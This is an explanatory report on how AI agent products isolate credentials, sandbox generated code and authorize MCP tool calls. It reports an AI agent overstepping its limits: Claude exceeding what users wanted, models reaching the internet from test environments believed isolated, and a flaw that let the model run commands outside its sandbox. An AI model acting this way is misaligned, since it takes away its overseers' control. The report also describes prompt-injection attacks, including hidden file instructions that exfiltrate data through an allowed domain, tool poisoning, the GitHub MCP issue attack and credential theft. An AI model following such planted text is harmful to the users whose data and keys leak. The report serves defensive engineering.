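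Amazon's customers faced a similar risk in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* describes two flaws that the security firm BeyondTrust found in the developer toolkit for AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. A crafted package name could make a function for installing software packages run commands. The sandbox's isolation held, but if the developer had given the sandbox a role in Amazon's cloud, that role's temporary credentials were available inside it and the commands could read them. Amazon first replaced an incomplete list of forbidden characters with a stricter rule, then issued another fix when BeyondTrust got around the rule.

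### Why Anthropic did not rely on weaker tokens

A developer can limit the damage from a stolen token by narrowing its scope, the set of actions it permits. For example, a token might only allow an agent to read one code repository. Anthropic calls this an obvious mitigation, but objects that it "encodes an assumption about what Claude can't do with a limited token". That assumption may stop being true as Claude improves.

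Anthropic had already seen assumptions of this kind go out of date in its harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it neared its context limit, so the engineers added context resets. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't have this problem, so the resets only added overhead. An outdated assumption about a token could do much more harm.

The objection is only partly convincing. The outside service enforces a token's scope, so a read-only token stays read-only however capable the model is. But a developer can't easily predict how much harm the permitted actions could do. A model with read access to a repository might find a password that a programmer left in an old file, and a more capable model is more likely to find it.

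The same uncertainty remains when an agent uses a service without holding the token, because a more capable model can also do more with legitimate calls. A narrow scope limits misuse even when the token is out of reach and can't be stolen. Anthropic still recommends narrow scopes and, in its GitHub documentation, tells developers to grant the minimum permissions.

### The redesign

Anthropic separated the "brain" (Claude and the harness) from the "hands" (the sandboxes and tools) and from the session log, partly for security reasons. The earlier design also had other problems. When the single container failed, the session was lost. To investigate a stuck session, an engineer had to open a shell inside a container that often held user data. Customers who wanted Claude to work on resources in their private networks had to connect those networks to Anthropic's or run the harness themselves.

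The new design has five main parts:

- The session log records every event and sits outside both the harness and the sandbox. The harness can add events and read back any part of the log, including material that no longer fits in the model's context.
- The harness keeps nothing that it would need after a crash. A replacement takes the session's identifier, fetches the log and resumes from the last event.
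- The sandbox is now a tool. The harness sends it a name and an input, and receives text in return. If the container fails, the model receives an error and can request a new container.
- The vault stores credentials outside the sandbox.
- The credential proxy fetches a credential from the vault and attaches it to a request to an outside service.

This boundary is structural because whatever code the model writes, the sandbox contains no copy of the credentials in the vault. It was added after some customers had already used the single-container version. OpenSSH's developers made a similar change when they moved the machine's private key out of the exposed process.

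### One call to an outside service

Suppose the small firm's mail agent runs on Managed Agents, and a supplier asks whether the firm has paid an invoice. The agent checks an online accounting service through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The developer has put an access token for the service in a vault and named that vault when starting the session. The agent's configuration contains the address of the service's MCP server but no token.

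1. The model outputs a tool call asking for the invoice.
2. The harness records the call and routes it to the proxy. The proxy also receives a token associated with the session, which is different from the accounting token.
3. The proxy uses the session token to fetch the accounting token from the vault.
4. The proxy attaches the accounting token to the request and sends it to the accounting service.
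5. The service checks the token and returns the invoice, which the harness adds to the log and the model's context.

| Component | Access to the accounting token |
|---|---|
| Model | None |
| Harness | None |
| Sandbox | None, and this call doesn't use the sandbox |
| Vault | Stores the token in encrypted form |
| Proxy | Has the token while making the call |
| Accounting service | Receives the token and checks it |

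The vault also restricts where each credential can go. According to Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults*, a credential for an MCP server works with only one server address, which is fixed when the credential is created. If somebody edits the agent's configuration to point to a different server, no credential matches and the agent connects without one. The API never returns stored secrets, even to the developer who supplied them. If the developer deletes a credential, running sessions lose access to it without a restart.

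Anyone with an API key (a password for programs) for a workspace can start a session that uses any vault in that workspace. If a developer puts such a key in the sandbox, generated code could use it to start sessions with other people's credentials, which would undo much of the separation between credentials and generated code.

### What an injected instruction can still reach

The table compares what an attacker could reach in each design once an injection has taken control of the model, assuming the developer has not put extra secrets in the sandbox.

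| Target | Single container | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|
| Access tokens | Generated code can read them | Out of reach of generated code |
| New sessions started with stolen tokens | Possible | The sandbox contains no token to steal |
| The harness and the session log | Probably exposed, because they share the container | Outside the sandbox |
| Files in the agent's workspace | Exposed | Exposed |
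| Services the agent may use | Open to misuse | Open to misuse |
| Sending data to an outside server | Possible if the network allows it | Possible if the network allows it |

The last three rows are the same in both designs. If the supplier's message leads the mail agent to send bank statements to a stranger, the proxy will attach the mailbox token to that call as it would to any other. The agent is still a confused deputy, even though it no longer holds the token.

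Preventing theft still helps considerably. A thief with the mailbox token could use it from another computer, long after the session ended, for anything the token allows. An attacker who controls only the agent can use only the tools the agent already has, and every call goes into a log that generated code can't alter. The firm can end the session when it notices the problem.

Other controls can reduce the remaining risk, but the developer has to configure them. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) lists permission policies among the service's features. Developers can also limit the sandbox's network access to approved hosts. Without that limit, an injected instruction could make the agent's code send workspace files to an outside server, which requires no credential.

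### Whether generated code can read the Git token

Git, which tracks changes to code, needs separate treatment because it runs inside the sandbox. In *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic explains that it uses each repository's access token to copy the repository into the new sandbox, then adds the token to the local Git remote (the setting for where Git sends and fetches changes). The agent can then push and pull without handling the token.

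This description leaves open whether other code in the sandbox could find the token. Git can store a token in a configuration file, as part of the remote's address. E2B, which provides sandboxes for agents, warns that any process or agent with access to the sandbox can read a token stored this way. E2B's software removes the token from the address unless the developer chooses an option whose name begins with "dangerously".

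*Managed Agents*, part of a set of instructions for coding agents, gives a more detailed account. The text comes from a third party's copy, but Anthropic's *Claude API skill* presents the set as the company's own. According to *Managed Agents*, the token never enters the container. Git requests leave the sandbox without the token, and a proxy on Anthropic's side adds it afterwards, so generated code can't read it.

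The main documentation doesn't settle whether code in the sandbox can read the GitHub token. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* stated that the token is for cloning and pushing and that API responses never include it, but did not specify where the token is kept during a session. hi120ki's April review, *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, concludes that code in the sandbox cannot access credentials, but appears to base this on Anthropic's description rather than a test. The code therefore probably cannot read the token, but the evidence comes from Anthropic, which built the system.

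Generated code can still push changes to the repository without reading the token, so it helps to limit what the token permits. GitHub offers tokens that can read a repository's contents but not change them. A firm whose agent only reviews code could use one of these, and GitHub would then reject any push prompted by an injected instruction.

### The effect on speed

In the single-container design, every session waited for a container to start before the model could respond, even if it never ran any code. The harness now starts the model immediately and requests a container only if the agent needs one. Anthropic reports that the median time to first token fell by roughly 60% and the 95th percentile (the time that only the slowest 5% of sessions exceed) fell by over 90%.

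These are the company's own figures, and it doesn't give the absolute times or the mix of sessions it tested. The figures cover only the wait for the first response. A session that runs code still needs a container at some point, so the whole task may not finish much sooner.

Still, the direction of the change is notable because security controls often make a system slower or less useful. For example, agents complete fewer tasks with CaMeL than without a defence. Moving the credentials doesn't restrict what the model may read or plan, so there is no obvious reason it would make agents complete fewer tasks. But it doesn't protect against the false or hostile data that CaMeL is designed to contain.

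### Sandboxes and tools on the customer's side

Because the sandbox is now a tool that the harness calls, it can run elsewhere. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* introduced self-hosted sandboxes, which run on the customer's infrastructure or with another provider. The agent's files and outgoing network traffic then stay in an environment the customer controls. The same post introduced MCP tunnels, which connect the agent to tools inside a private network without exposing those tools to the public internet.

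Anthropic still receives some of the customer's data under these options, because it runs the harness. Whatever a tool returns to the model leaves the private network. If the mail agent looks up an invoice through a tunnel, the invoice enters the model's context.

Self-hosting also makes customers more responsible for keeping credentials separate. For example, an administrator could carelessly include a powerful key in a sandbox image. In its documentation on self-hosted environments for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic warns that Claude can use any GitHub credential that a session can read, with all the access that the credential grants. It advises customers to leave long-lived keys out of the image and create credentials for each session. Customers can route Git traffic through Anthropic's proxy if all the session's repositories are on github.com, but they have to choose this option,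 so a boundary that Anthropic built into its own service can depend on the customer's settings.

In June 2026, Anthropic announced in another post titled *New in Claude Managed Agents* that it had extended the vaults to programs that expect a secret in an environment variable. The sandbox gets a placeholder, and the real secret replaces it when a request leaves. According to Anthropic's API reference, developers can restrict the replacement to certain hosts and certain parts of the request. The choice of parts matters because a service might store or display the body of a request, including any secret in it.

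This arrangement gives generated code more freedom than an MCP tool does. The accounting service's MCP server might offer only a search for invoices, whereas a program with a working placeholder can send the service any request that the secret authorises. The secret stays hidden in both cases, but its scope matters more when no narrow tool limits the requests.

Google uses the same pattern. *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* (Schmid, 2026) describes how agents on Google's Gemini service use a dummy GitHub token in the sandbox and how a proxy replaces it with the real one in outgoing requests.

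### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

Docker Sandboxes had both strong isolation and a credential proxy, but an attacker could still have stolen its users' keys. The product runs coding agents in small virtual machines, each separate from the developer's computer (the host). A package called a kit defines each agent. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the kit specifies which requests need a credential and which header should carry it, while the developer supplies the secret on the host. The agent has only a placeholder, and a proxy on the host adds the secret when the agent makes a matching request.

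IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务* (2026) reports that Peyton Kennedy of the security firm Endor Labs found that the proxy did not properly check where it was sending the key. When a developer approved a kit, Docker recorded the domains that could receive the key. On later runs, it ignored those domains and checked only whether the developer had approved the service, such as OpenAI or GitHub. If an update to a third-party kit replaced the service's address with an attacker's server, the proxy would send the real key there without asking the developer again.

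The logs recorded that the connection was allowed, but not that the proxy had added a key to it, so an administrator would have seen an ordinary entry.

The flaw, CVE-2026-136998, affected 13 services that shared the same code. It was present from version 0.43.0 until Docker released version 0.55.0 on 30 November 2026. PCQuest reports that the flaw was demonstrated with a test Anthropic credential, and that the published findings do not confirm widespread exploitation. A stolen key could have let an attacker run up charges on the victim's account, and a stolen GitHub token might have exposed private code.

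The attack exploited a failure in the configured control at the proxy. The structural boundary held, and no one had to escape from the virtual machine or read the key inside it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation would have required the proxy to check every request's destination, but Docker relied on an approval the developer had given to an earlier version of the kit.

Docker tightened related checks in the weeks before the fix. According to Docker's release notes (2026), version 0.51.0, from 3 November, stopped adding custom secrets to requests unless the developer had listed the destination hosts. Version 0.54.0, from 16 November, strengthened the checks on kit permissions, so some developers had to reconfirm existing permissions. Neither change closed the gap for the 13 built-in services.

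In version 0.55.0, the proxy sends a credential only to destinations the developer has approved for it, with separate approvals for API keys and OAuth tokens (which let a program use an account without its password). If a credential has no approved destination, Docker treats the credential as missing. A mistake in the approvals will therefore tend to break a connection rather than send a key to the wrong server.

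Anthropic's vault would probably have blocked this attack, because it stores the server's address with the credential rather than with the agent's configuration. An attacker who changed the configuration would get a connection without a token. Docker's kits have more influence over credentials. Docker documents a setting that lets a kit turn off the placeholder for an OAuth token, so that the real token enters the sandbox.

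## Coding agents: approval prompts first, sandboxes later

Claude Managed Agents normally runs generated code on Anthropic's servers, but coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor usually run on a developer's own computer, where login keys and private files are also stored. These agents have to edit files and run commands to be useful, and they read a lot of text written by strangers, such as downloaded code and bug reports. Anthropic first relied on developers to approve Claude Code's risky actions. It later added a sandbox enforced by the operating system, but left it off by default.

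### A prompt before each command

According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code at launch could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) or using the network. Anthropic considered this workable because developers can read such commands and judge their risk.

The harness enforces the pause, but the protection depends on how carefully the developer reads the prompt. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that users approved about 93% of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 97% in August. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, though they may do so for reasons unrelated to safety.

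An experiment in the August post gives stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. At one point in each session, testers saw the text of a clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary prompt. The command never ran, whatever they chose. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

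The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic used the results to justify a change to its own product. Still, the gap is large enough that these factors seem unlikely to explain all of it.

The change made auto mode the default. In auto mode, a classifier, rather than the user, reviews actions. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so both reviews together would have stopped 943.

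Experienced users may supervise differently. Anthropic found that they approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Interrupting can catch an agent that is drifting off course, but it may come too late to stop a single command that deletes or sends something.

### What the classifier can't settle

Auto mode is a filter, like the ones around Copilot, but by design it also limits what its classifier sees. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the files or web pages the agent has read. Hostile text in a file therefore can't reach the classifier directly, though it can still influence the tool calls it receives.

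Anthropic tested an early version of the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. It let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to clean up some proposed changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls the classifier "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary" in its documentation.

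In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work but also told it to send cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and network destinations could have prevented the leak.

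### What the operating system enforces

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) introduced a sandbox with both limits. The sandbox's main advantage over a prompt or classifier is that it continues to apply while a command runs.

When a developer asks the agent to run a project's tests, the tests can start other programs, which can start more. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* points out that a control inside the agent can check the command beforehand but can't see or restrict what the resulting processes do. Claude Code's sandbox uses facilities below the application, Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, and its limits cover every process that a command starts.

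By default, sandboxed commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the developer has added. They can read almost the whole computer, including files that contain credentials, unless the developer blocks those files.

According to Anthropic's sandbox documentation, the network limit relies on a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. On Linux, a command runs in a separate network environment with no direct connection to the outside. On macOS, Seatbelt blocks every connection except the one to the proxy. On both systems, the proxy compares each requested hostname with a list of allowed domains, which starts empty. When a command needs a new domain, the user decides whether to allow it, or the classifier does in auto mode. A developer can lock the list so that the proxy blocks every domain that isn't on it.

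The sandbox needs both limits. Without the network limit, a hostile test program could read the developer's login key and send it to an attacker, because the sandbox allows most reads. Without the file limit, the program could change a script that the computer runs at the next login, and that script would run outside the sandbox with full network access.

Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, but it didn't publish the number of users, the period or the method of comparison. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks sandboxing stopped, though fewer prompts may help people pay attention to the ones that remain.

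### When an allowed destination is enough

The proxy normally checks only the name of the destination and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can therefore let data leak. A program can also misstate its destination, since the proxy relies on the hostname the program supplies.

A flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, shows how data can leak through an allowed domain. Cowork runs generated code in a virtual machine and has to allow traffic to Anthropic's service. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because it went to an allowed domain.

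Anthropic fixed this by adding another proxy, which accepts requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry the virtual machine's own session token. The company now assumes that allowing a domain allows every function available there. Copilot's list of allowed domains had the same weakness, because Teams and Bing forwarded data for an attacker.

Even a complete network block works only if it is implemented correctly. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had reached the internet from test environments the companies had believed were isolated, according to TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*. Anthropic then temporarily halted its external cyber evaluations, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and OpenAI paused some model training for two weeks, according to *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

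### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Unlike Claude Code, Codex starts with a sandbox, and the user decides on requests to go beyond it. The table compares the two products on a developer's own machine. The Codex column follows OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for commands | Off | On |
| Review of risky actions | Classifier | User, when an action would leave the sandbox |
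| Where commands can write | Wherever the user can, subject to review | Current project and temporary folders |
| Network access for commands | Available, subject to review | Off |
| Sandbox on Windows itself | None | Available |

Claude Code's classifier became the default in stages. Since version 2.1.283, it has been the default for new interactive sessions in the terminal and Visual Studio Code on every plan, unless a setting or the choice of model prevents this. Anthropic therefore replaced approval prompts with classifier review by default, but kept the sandbox, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, optional.

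Codex also has an option similar to a classifier, Auto-review, in which a second agent reviews only the requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as requests to leave the sandbox. If the reviewer misjudges one request, the sandbox still applies to commands that stay inside it. In Claude Code's default setup, no operating-system limit applies to a command that the classifier wrongly approves.

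The cloud version of OpenAI's Codex also splits each task into two phases. The setup phase can use the network and any configured secrets to install what the project needs. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, disconnects the network before the agent starts. Code that the agent runs therefore can't steal those secrets. Claude Managed Agents achieves the same result with a credential proxy.

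### Programs that start outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands but not the agent's other ways of acting. The built-in tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules, so the Read tool may still be able to open a file that the sandbox hides from commands. Local MCP servers run with the user's full access, as do hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session.

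Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's contents before asking whether the user trusted the folder. In one, Claude Code read a downloaded project's settings file at startup and ran a hook defined in it. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading or running the project's configuration.

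The sandbox would not have restricted the hook, because hooks run outside it. A developer can instead run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, so that the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers have the same limits as shell commands. As with NemoClaw's wrapper around OpenClaw, the components inside still share whatever access the outer boundary allows.

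### Configuration files the agent can write

The agent has to change files in the project folder, but some files there control the agent itself. If a sandboxed command can add a hook to the settings, Claude Code may later run that hook outside the sandbox. The command could therefore get around the sandbox with an ordinary file write.

Both products protect some of these files inside the writable folder. Codex makes its own configuration folders and the folder Git uses for its records read-only. Claude Code's sandbox blocks changes to its settings, skills, hooks and MCP configuration, and to shell startup files and some editor folders. A rule that allows writing to a protected path doesn't remove this protection, but a developer can switch off all the sandbox's file limits.

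These are lists of exceptions to a general permission to write, so somebody has to think of every dangerous file. On Linux, the list in Anthropic's separate runtime also misses configuration files created later in a session, because the runtime builds the list when it starts. Anthropic advises users to review writable paths and new files after unattended runs.

NVIDIA recommends blocking agents from changing any agent configuration file, wherever it is, even with the user's approval. The developer would have to edit the file by hand. The restriction covers instruction files as well as programs, including Cursor's rules file and the instruction files for Claude and GitHub Copilot. A hostile sentence in such a file can influence every later session that loads it.

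### Approvals that cover too much

An approval prompt is less useful if one answer covers many later actions. OpenAI says Codex users can approve an action once or approve that type of action. Claude Code also lets users write allow rules that approve matching commands in advance.

By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules covered all use of a programming language such as Python. A developer might add such a rule to avoid repeated questions about a harmless script, but it also approves any other Python program, including one the agent has just written. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules it recognises as this broad so that the classifier can review the commands. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

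NVIDIA recommends fresh approval for each action that would break the sandbox's limits, and rejects approving an exception once and then letting it run many times. This would prevent the reuse of old approvals but bring back many of the interruptions, unless the sandbox already permits most ordinary work. Docker's credential proxy had a related problem, because it relied on an earlier approval after the destination had changed.

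### Commands that leave the sandbox

When a command fails because the sandbox blocks something it needs, Claude Code lets the model request another attempt outside the sandbox. In Manual mode the user normally decides whether to allow it, and in auto mode the classifier does. In the mode that skips permission checks, the command runs without approval from either.

An allow rule can remove this decision too. If a developer has approved a command in advance, the rule also approves running it outside the sandbox, without file and network limits, even if the developer meant only to permit the command itself.

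CVE-2026-42074, described by the security firm Miggo, shows the danger of letting a model control this exception. With the affected project's default settings, the model could run any command outside the sandbox by setting an option in its tool call. The project's trust model classified the model as untrusted, yet the model's output determined whether a command was sandboxed. Disabling the exception by default would close this path, though some legitimate commands would fail.

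Claude Code users can disable the exception with a setting called strict sandbox mode. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could re-enable the exception after a user had disabled it. Anthropic changed the order of precedence so that a project can no longer override the user's choice to disable it. Commands on a separate exclusion list run outside the sandbox even in strict mode.

Claude Code also runs commands without the sandbox by default if the sandbox software isn't installed or the system doesn't support it. A company that relies on the sandbox has to change another setting so that Claude Code won't start without it.

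### NVIDIA's list as a check

NVIDIA's red team, which tests AI systems by attacking them, lists three controls as mandatory and recommends six more. The table compares Claude Code with these controls when its sandbox is on and its other settings are at their defaults.

| Control | NVIDIA's rating | Claude Code with the sandbox on |
|---|---|---|
| Limit network destinations | Mandatory | For sandboxed commands |
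| Block writes outside the project | Mandatory | For sandboxed commands, with a few extra writable folders |
| Block changes to agent configuration | Mandatory | For sandboxed commands and listed files |
| Block reads outside the project | Recommended | Optional |
| Sandbox the whole application | Recommended | Requires a separate setup |
| Use a separate operating-system kernel | Recommended | Requires a virtual machine |
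| Ask again for every exception | Recommended | No, Claude Code can remember approvals |
| Keep secrets away from the agent | Recommended | Optional, through placeholders or blocked files |
| Prevent old code and secrets from accumulating | Recommended | Left to the developer |

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and without it Claude Code has none of the three mandatory controls at the operating-system level. Codex's defaults come closer, because they limit network access and file writes and protect several configuration folders, though not every file on NVIDIA's list.

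NVIDIA bases the list on its red team's experience and doesn't report how many attacks each control stops. The list also leaves out harm from wrong or manipulated output. An agent that meets all nine conditions could still add a security flaw to the developer's code, since its task is to change that code.

### Why the sandbox is optional

Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance". Each new capability needs configuration, and some tools, such as Docker, don't work inside the sandbox. Many database programs can't connect because they don't use the proxy. On recent versions of Ubuntu Linux, an administrator may have to change a security policy before the sandbox can start.

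Speed is a weaker reason. Anthropic's documentation describes the overhead as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower. A full virtual machine adds more overhead because it has to start its own operating system.

Other tasks, such as managing containers or working with a database elsewhere on the machine, need access that a sandbox is meant to deny. A developer can exclude one tool from the sandbox, but this may give the agent more access than intended. If Docker runs outside the sandbox and the agent can write a file that controls what Docker runs, the agent can use Docker to get around the limits.

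These problems justify exceptions, but they don't show that the sandbox has to be off by default. OpenAI ships Codex with its sandbox on and lets users approve actions that need more access. Users who run into too many failures may turn off all protections. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions already started in the mode that skips permission checks, according to Anthropic's August post.

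Anthropic made a different choice for Cowork, whose generated code always runs in a virtual machine. It reasoned that office workers can't be expected to judge shell commands, while developers can. But the testers in Anthropic's coding study approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands, so developers may also need a boundary that is on by default.

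## The Model Context Protocol: authorization added after release

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that connects agents to local and remote servers that provide tools. Coding agents get many of their extra tools from local MCP servers, which Claude Code runs outside its sandbox. Anthropic published MCP in November 2024 without any rules about who may call a server. Four later revisions added such rules, but all of them leave authorization optional. The rules also don't govern how much one server's text can influence the model's use of other tools.

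### Hosts, clients and servers

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* describes three kinds of component. The host is the application that a person uses, such as Claude Code, and it includes the harness. A server offers tools, such as one for searching a mailbox. The host creates one client for each server, and that client connects only to that server.

Suppose the small firm connects its mail agent to two servers, one for the mailbox and one for the accounting service. When a supplier asks about an invoice, the agent works as follows.

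1. Each client asks its server for a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in words and the format of its arguments.
2. The host puts this list into the model's context, together with the owner's request and the supplier's message.
3. The model outputs a call to the accounting tool, with the invoice number as an argument.
4. The accounting client sends the call to its server, with an access token if the server requires one.
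5. The server returns the invoice, and the host adds it to the context.

The model therefore reads every server's descriptions and results. It doesn't need to read the access token, which the client sends in a request header.

One of the protocol's design principles is that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The separate connections support this, because the mailbox server receives only the calls addressed to it. But the host combines text from all the servers in one context, and the model that reads it can call any of them. The model can therefore carry data and instructions from one server to another.

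### What the first version left to developers

The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2024) stated that authentication (establishing who is calling) and authorization (deciding what the caller may do) were not part of the core specification. Clients and servers could agree on their own methods. Each developer therefore had to decide whether to check callers and how to issue and store credentials. The specification also directed hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before running any tool, but stated that the protocol could not enforce this.

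The lack of authorization mattered less at first because the protocol was originally used within a single computer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Secure Practices for Using MCP Servers* explains that a private pipe connected the agent to the tool, and the operating system limited which programs could use it. But a server that communicates over HTTP accepts requests from any program that can reach it, unless its developer adds a check.

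Local servers have a different weakness, which is that each server can read the others' keys. The usual setup stores all the keys in one plain-text configuration file, and every server runs with the user's permissions. The article promotes a vendor's product, but this weakness follows from how user accounts work. The later revisions don't remove it, because they specify that local servers should take credentials from their environment instead of following the authorization rules.

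### Four revisions

The March 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol added an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard. If a client sends a request without a token, the server refuses it and indicates where to get one. The client then opens a login page in the user's browser. When the user approves access, an authorization server issues a token, and the client attaches it to every later request.

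The table lists the main changes to authorization, based on the changelogs for June 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025), November 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and July 2026 (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Revision | What it added | Problem it addressed | Status for those who support authorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | A common framework based on OAuth | Remote servers had no shared way to check callers | Recommended for HTTP |
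| June 2025 | A requirement to name the server that a token is for | A malicious server could obtain tokens for other services | Mandatory for clients |
| November 2025 | Requests for further permissions as the need arises | Clients might ask for broad access at the first login | Recommended |
| July 2026 | A check on which authorization server sent a login reply | A client could send one service's login code to another | Mandatory for clients if the reply names its sender |

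The last column applies only to developers who choose to support authorization. Authorization is optional under the Model Context Protocol's rules of March, June and November 2025, and under its *Authorization* (2026), which belongs to the July 2026 revision. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reported that this revision mandates OAuth 2.1. But the requirement covers only the authorization servers of systems that support authorization, so a server that accepts calls from anyone can still comply with the protocol.

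Authorization is optional in MCP because some servers, such as one that publishes weather forecasts, don't need to identify their callers. But a company can't assume that a server protects private data just because it complies with MCP.

The July 2026 check addresses the OAuth mix-up attack, in which an attacker who runs one authorization server tries to get a client to send it a login code issued by another, legitimate server. The client records which authorization server should reply and, before using the code, checks that the reply names that server. If the reply names no server and the authorization server hasn't advertised that it includes its name, the client continues anyway. The maintainers expect to make the name mandatory in a future revision.

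Developers also changed how an unfamiliar client identifies itself. Under the older method, a client could register automatically with any authorization server that allowed it. According to *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026), the November 2025 revision began recommending instead that a client use as its identifier a web address where it publishes a description of itself. The authorization server can then decide whether to trust the client based on that address's domain. The July revision deprecated automatic registration, although existing systems can still use it.

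The same revision removed sessions from the protocol, so any copy of a server can answer any request. A server that needs to remember something can give the model a handle, a short identifier that the model passes back in a later call. SC Media reports that the security company Akamai warned that attackers might manipulate state held by the client to reach other people's data. A handle in the model's context is also exposed to prompt injection, so the server has to check that each handle belongs to the user named by the token.

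### Why a token should name its server

An MCP server is often a small program in front of another service. The firm's accounting server, for example, receives the agent's calls and then queries the accounting company's interface. The simplest design would have the server accept a token meant for the accounting company and forward it unchanged. The protocol's authorization rules forbid this practice, which is called token passthrough.

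Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) explains some of the risks. A client with such a token can go directly to the accounting company, bypassing any limits or checks in the MCP server. The MCP server also can't tell its clients apart, so its records don't show who did what. A dishonest server operator would also have a token that works somewhere else.

The rules prevent this by binding each token to one server:

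1. The client includes the MCP server's address when it asks the user for permission, and again when it asks for the token.
2. The authorization server issues a token that names this address as its audience, the service that should accept it.
3. The MCP server checks the audience and rejects tokens meant for anyone else.
4. If the MCP server needs to call another service, it obtains a separate token for that service.

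Suppose the firm also connects a malicious calendar server, and both the calendar and accounting servers accept tokens from the same login service. Without binding, the calendar server could present the owner's token to the accounting server and read the firm's invoices. Binding prevents this because the token names the calendar server, so the accounting server rejects it.

A bound token resembles the capabilities that Hardy preferred, because it both identifies a particular service and grants access. But binding requires the client, the authorization server and the service receiving the token to cooperate. Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* acknowledges that binding works only when the authorization server supports it, though clients must send the service's address regardless. If the accounting server doesn't check the audience, the calendar server can still use its copy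 of the token there. Binding also can't stop a thief from using an accounting token at the accounting server, so the rules recommend short-lived tokens.

The vaults in Claude Managed Agents add a similar restriction on the sending side, by tying each stored credential to one server address.

The rules also cover a confused deputy attack that token binding doesn't prevent. Some MCP servers act as proxies and use one fixed identity with an outside service for all their clients. The outside service may store the user's approval of this identity and skip the consent prompt when a new, malicious client connects through the proxy. The proxy must therefore get the user's consent for each newly registered client before it forwards that client's login request.

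### Valid tokens and hostile text

Authorization controls who may call a server, but not whether text from that server may influence how the model uses other servers. Two cases from 2025 show this difference.

In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs described tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains instructions for the model. For example, the description of a currency conversion tool might tell the model to copy outgoing mail to a certain address. The host puts this description into the context at the start, so it can affect the model even if nobody uses the tool. If the model complies, the mailbox server receives a properly formed request with a valid token.

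Jing and colleagues point out that tool descriptions can change which tools a model selects before any tool has returned a result. A server can also change a description after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull.

In May 2025 Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through GitHub's own MCP server, which was not malicious. A stranger opened an issue in a public repository and hid instructions in it. When the repository's owner asked an agent to look at the open issues, the agent read the instructions, fetched information from the owner's private repositories and published it in the public one. The owner's token covered all these repositories, so every call was authorized.

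| | Tool poisoning | GitHub server case |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the hostile text | The server's developer | A stranger whose text an honest server returned |
| When the model read it | When the host loaded the tools | When the agent read the issue |
| What the text influenced | Calls to other tools | Later calls to the same server |
| How the data could leave | In the arguments of a tool call | In a public contribution on GitHub |
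| Effect of stricter login checks | None, because the user connected the server | None, because the agent acted with the owner's token |

In the GitHub case, a token limited to the public repository would have prevented the agent from reading the private ones. This is ordinary least privilege, which works here because the task needed only one repository. Such a token would not help someone who wants the agent to compare a public bug report with private code.

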